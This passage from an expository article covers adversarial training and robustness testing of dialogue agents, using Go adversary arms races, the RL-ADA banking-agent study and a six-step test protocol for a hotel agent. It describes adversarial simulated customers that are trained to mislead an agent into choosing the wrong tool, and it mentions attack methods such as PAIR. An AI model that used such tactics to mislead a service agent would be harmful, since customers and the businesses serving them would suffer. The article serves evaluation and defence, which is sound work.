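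The defences did help. At 4,096 visits the outsider won only 4% of games, and attacks required more compute. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so beating one is weak evidence that a system is robust.

The arms race also shows that a program can seem robust only because the adversary testing it is weak. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather badly against the programs they were trying to beat, so a tester might have concluded that those programs were robust. But the ninth adversary later beat all three programs, which showed that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

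### How close dialogue research has come

Few dialogue studies, if any, appear to have run this check in full. As part of its stopping rule, GAIA trains the resisting user somewhat further while the persuader stays fixed, but it does this to decide when to stop training. The safety-trained models were tested against PAIR and X-Teaming, which write new attacks for the finished model but do not train an attacker's weights on it. Cheng, Wei and Hsieh's white-box attacks on the retrained negotiator worked in a similar way.

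The nearest example for service conversations is *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026), which trained a banking support agent with 3 billion parameters and an adversarial customer with 7 billion. The agent has to choose the right tool from six, such as one for disputing a charge. The customer earns reward for sounding realistic, not saying outright what it wants, and leading the agent to the wrong tool. The two take turns training, each against a frozen version of the other and mostly on conversations that went badly.

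| Match | Agent's version | Customer's version | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | 59% |
| 2 | Retrained once | Original | 68% |
| 3 | Retrained once | Retrained once | 56% |
| 4 | Retrained twice | Retrained once | 64% |
| 5 | Retrained twice | Retrained twice | 62% |

Between matches 2 and 3, only the customer learned, and the agent's win rate fell from 68% to 56%, which wiped out the gain from its own training. Between matches 4 and 5, the same procedure lowered the win rate by only two points. The agent may have become harder to beat, but Narayanan and colleagues warn that differences below about ten points show only a direction. The customer also continued from its previous version instead of starting afresh, so it may have been stuck, like some of the Go adversaries.

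Training stops when the agent's win rate has stayed at 60% or more for two matches and has changed by no more than five points. The paper proposes this rule as a practical substitute for measuring how exploitable the agent is. In Go, the same rule could have ended training too early whenever an adversary got stuck. On 12 fixed test scenarios, the number the agent handled correctly from start to finish rose from three to six, while the number it failed outright stayed at four.

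Go results may not carry over to dialogue. A Go adversary can only place stones or pass, so all its wins are valid, but a simulated customer's wins need a validity check. Conversation also offers far more moves than Go, so covering every weakness in training should be harder. On the other hand, a language model has already learned a great deal about how people behave before adversarial training begins, whereas KataGo learned Go only from its own games. An experiment is needed to show which of these differences matters more.

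### A test protocol

A developer who has trained a hotel agent against an adversarial customer could check the result in six steps. The least expensive steps come first, so if the agent fails early, the developer doesn't have to pay for the rest.

1. **Held-out partners.** Before training starts, set aside at least three simulated customers from different model families, and build them in different ways. One might be a prompted model, one a simulator fine-tuned on real users and one an agenda-based program. Run the untrained agent and an agent trained with a frozen customer on the same set, to show whether a low score comes from a weakness or from a difficult customer. The judge needs changing as well as the customer. *EmoDistill* (2026) tested its trained negotiator with two unfamiliar models, where it kept a substantial lead over the untrained version but a smaller one over its closest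 rival. It also repeated the last stage of training with labels from a different model, and found no significant difference between the two negotiators.

2. **Both roles.** If agent and customer learned together, test the customer too, by pairing it with an agent from outside the project. A customer that makes sense only to its training partner is a sign of collusion. In a symmetrical game such as Deal or No Deal, let the trained agent play both seats, and report what it earned as well as how often it reached a deal.

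3. **The worst case as well as the average.** In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the system trained with the simplest agenda-based customer averaged 82% over all six customers but managed only 54% with one of them. Report both figures, and run enough conversations to trust them. At a success rate near 60%, it takes about 1,500 independent conversations per agent to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference.

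4. **Ordinary users.** Repeat the tests that the agent passed before adversarial training, with cooperative customers and harmless requests. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) made this a standard part of its experiments, because a model shouldn't gain robustness at the expense of its performance on normal inputs. For the hotel agent, count needless confirmation questions and customers who give up, since a success rate may miss both.

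5. **A fresh adversary.** Freeze the agent and attack it with a new adversary under the validity rules written down at the start. A prompt search like StressSim's is a cheap way to begin, and a newly trained model is the stronger test. Use several starting points, in case one gets stuck, and include at least one adversary that has never seen an earlier version of the agent. Report the agent's success rate at several attack budgets. The lowest rate among valid conversations is an upper limit on its true worst case, and the cost of reaching it shows how much protection the training bought.

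6. **People.** Recruit people who have a reason to care about the outcome, and let them leave whenever they like. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulator that stops resisting under sales pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish, so a sales agent can pass the first five steps and still drive people away. With 100 people per agent, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, a gap of less than about 14 points at a success rate near 60% could be luck. Ask the people what they wanted before the conversation and compare it with what they got, because a customer whose hotel has no parking may not find out until Friday.
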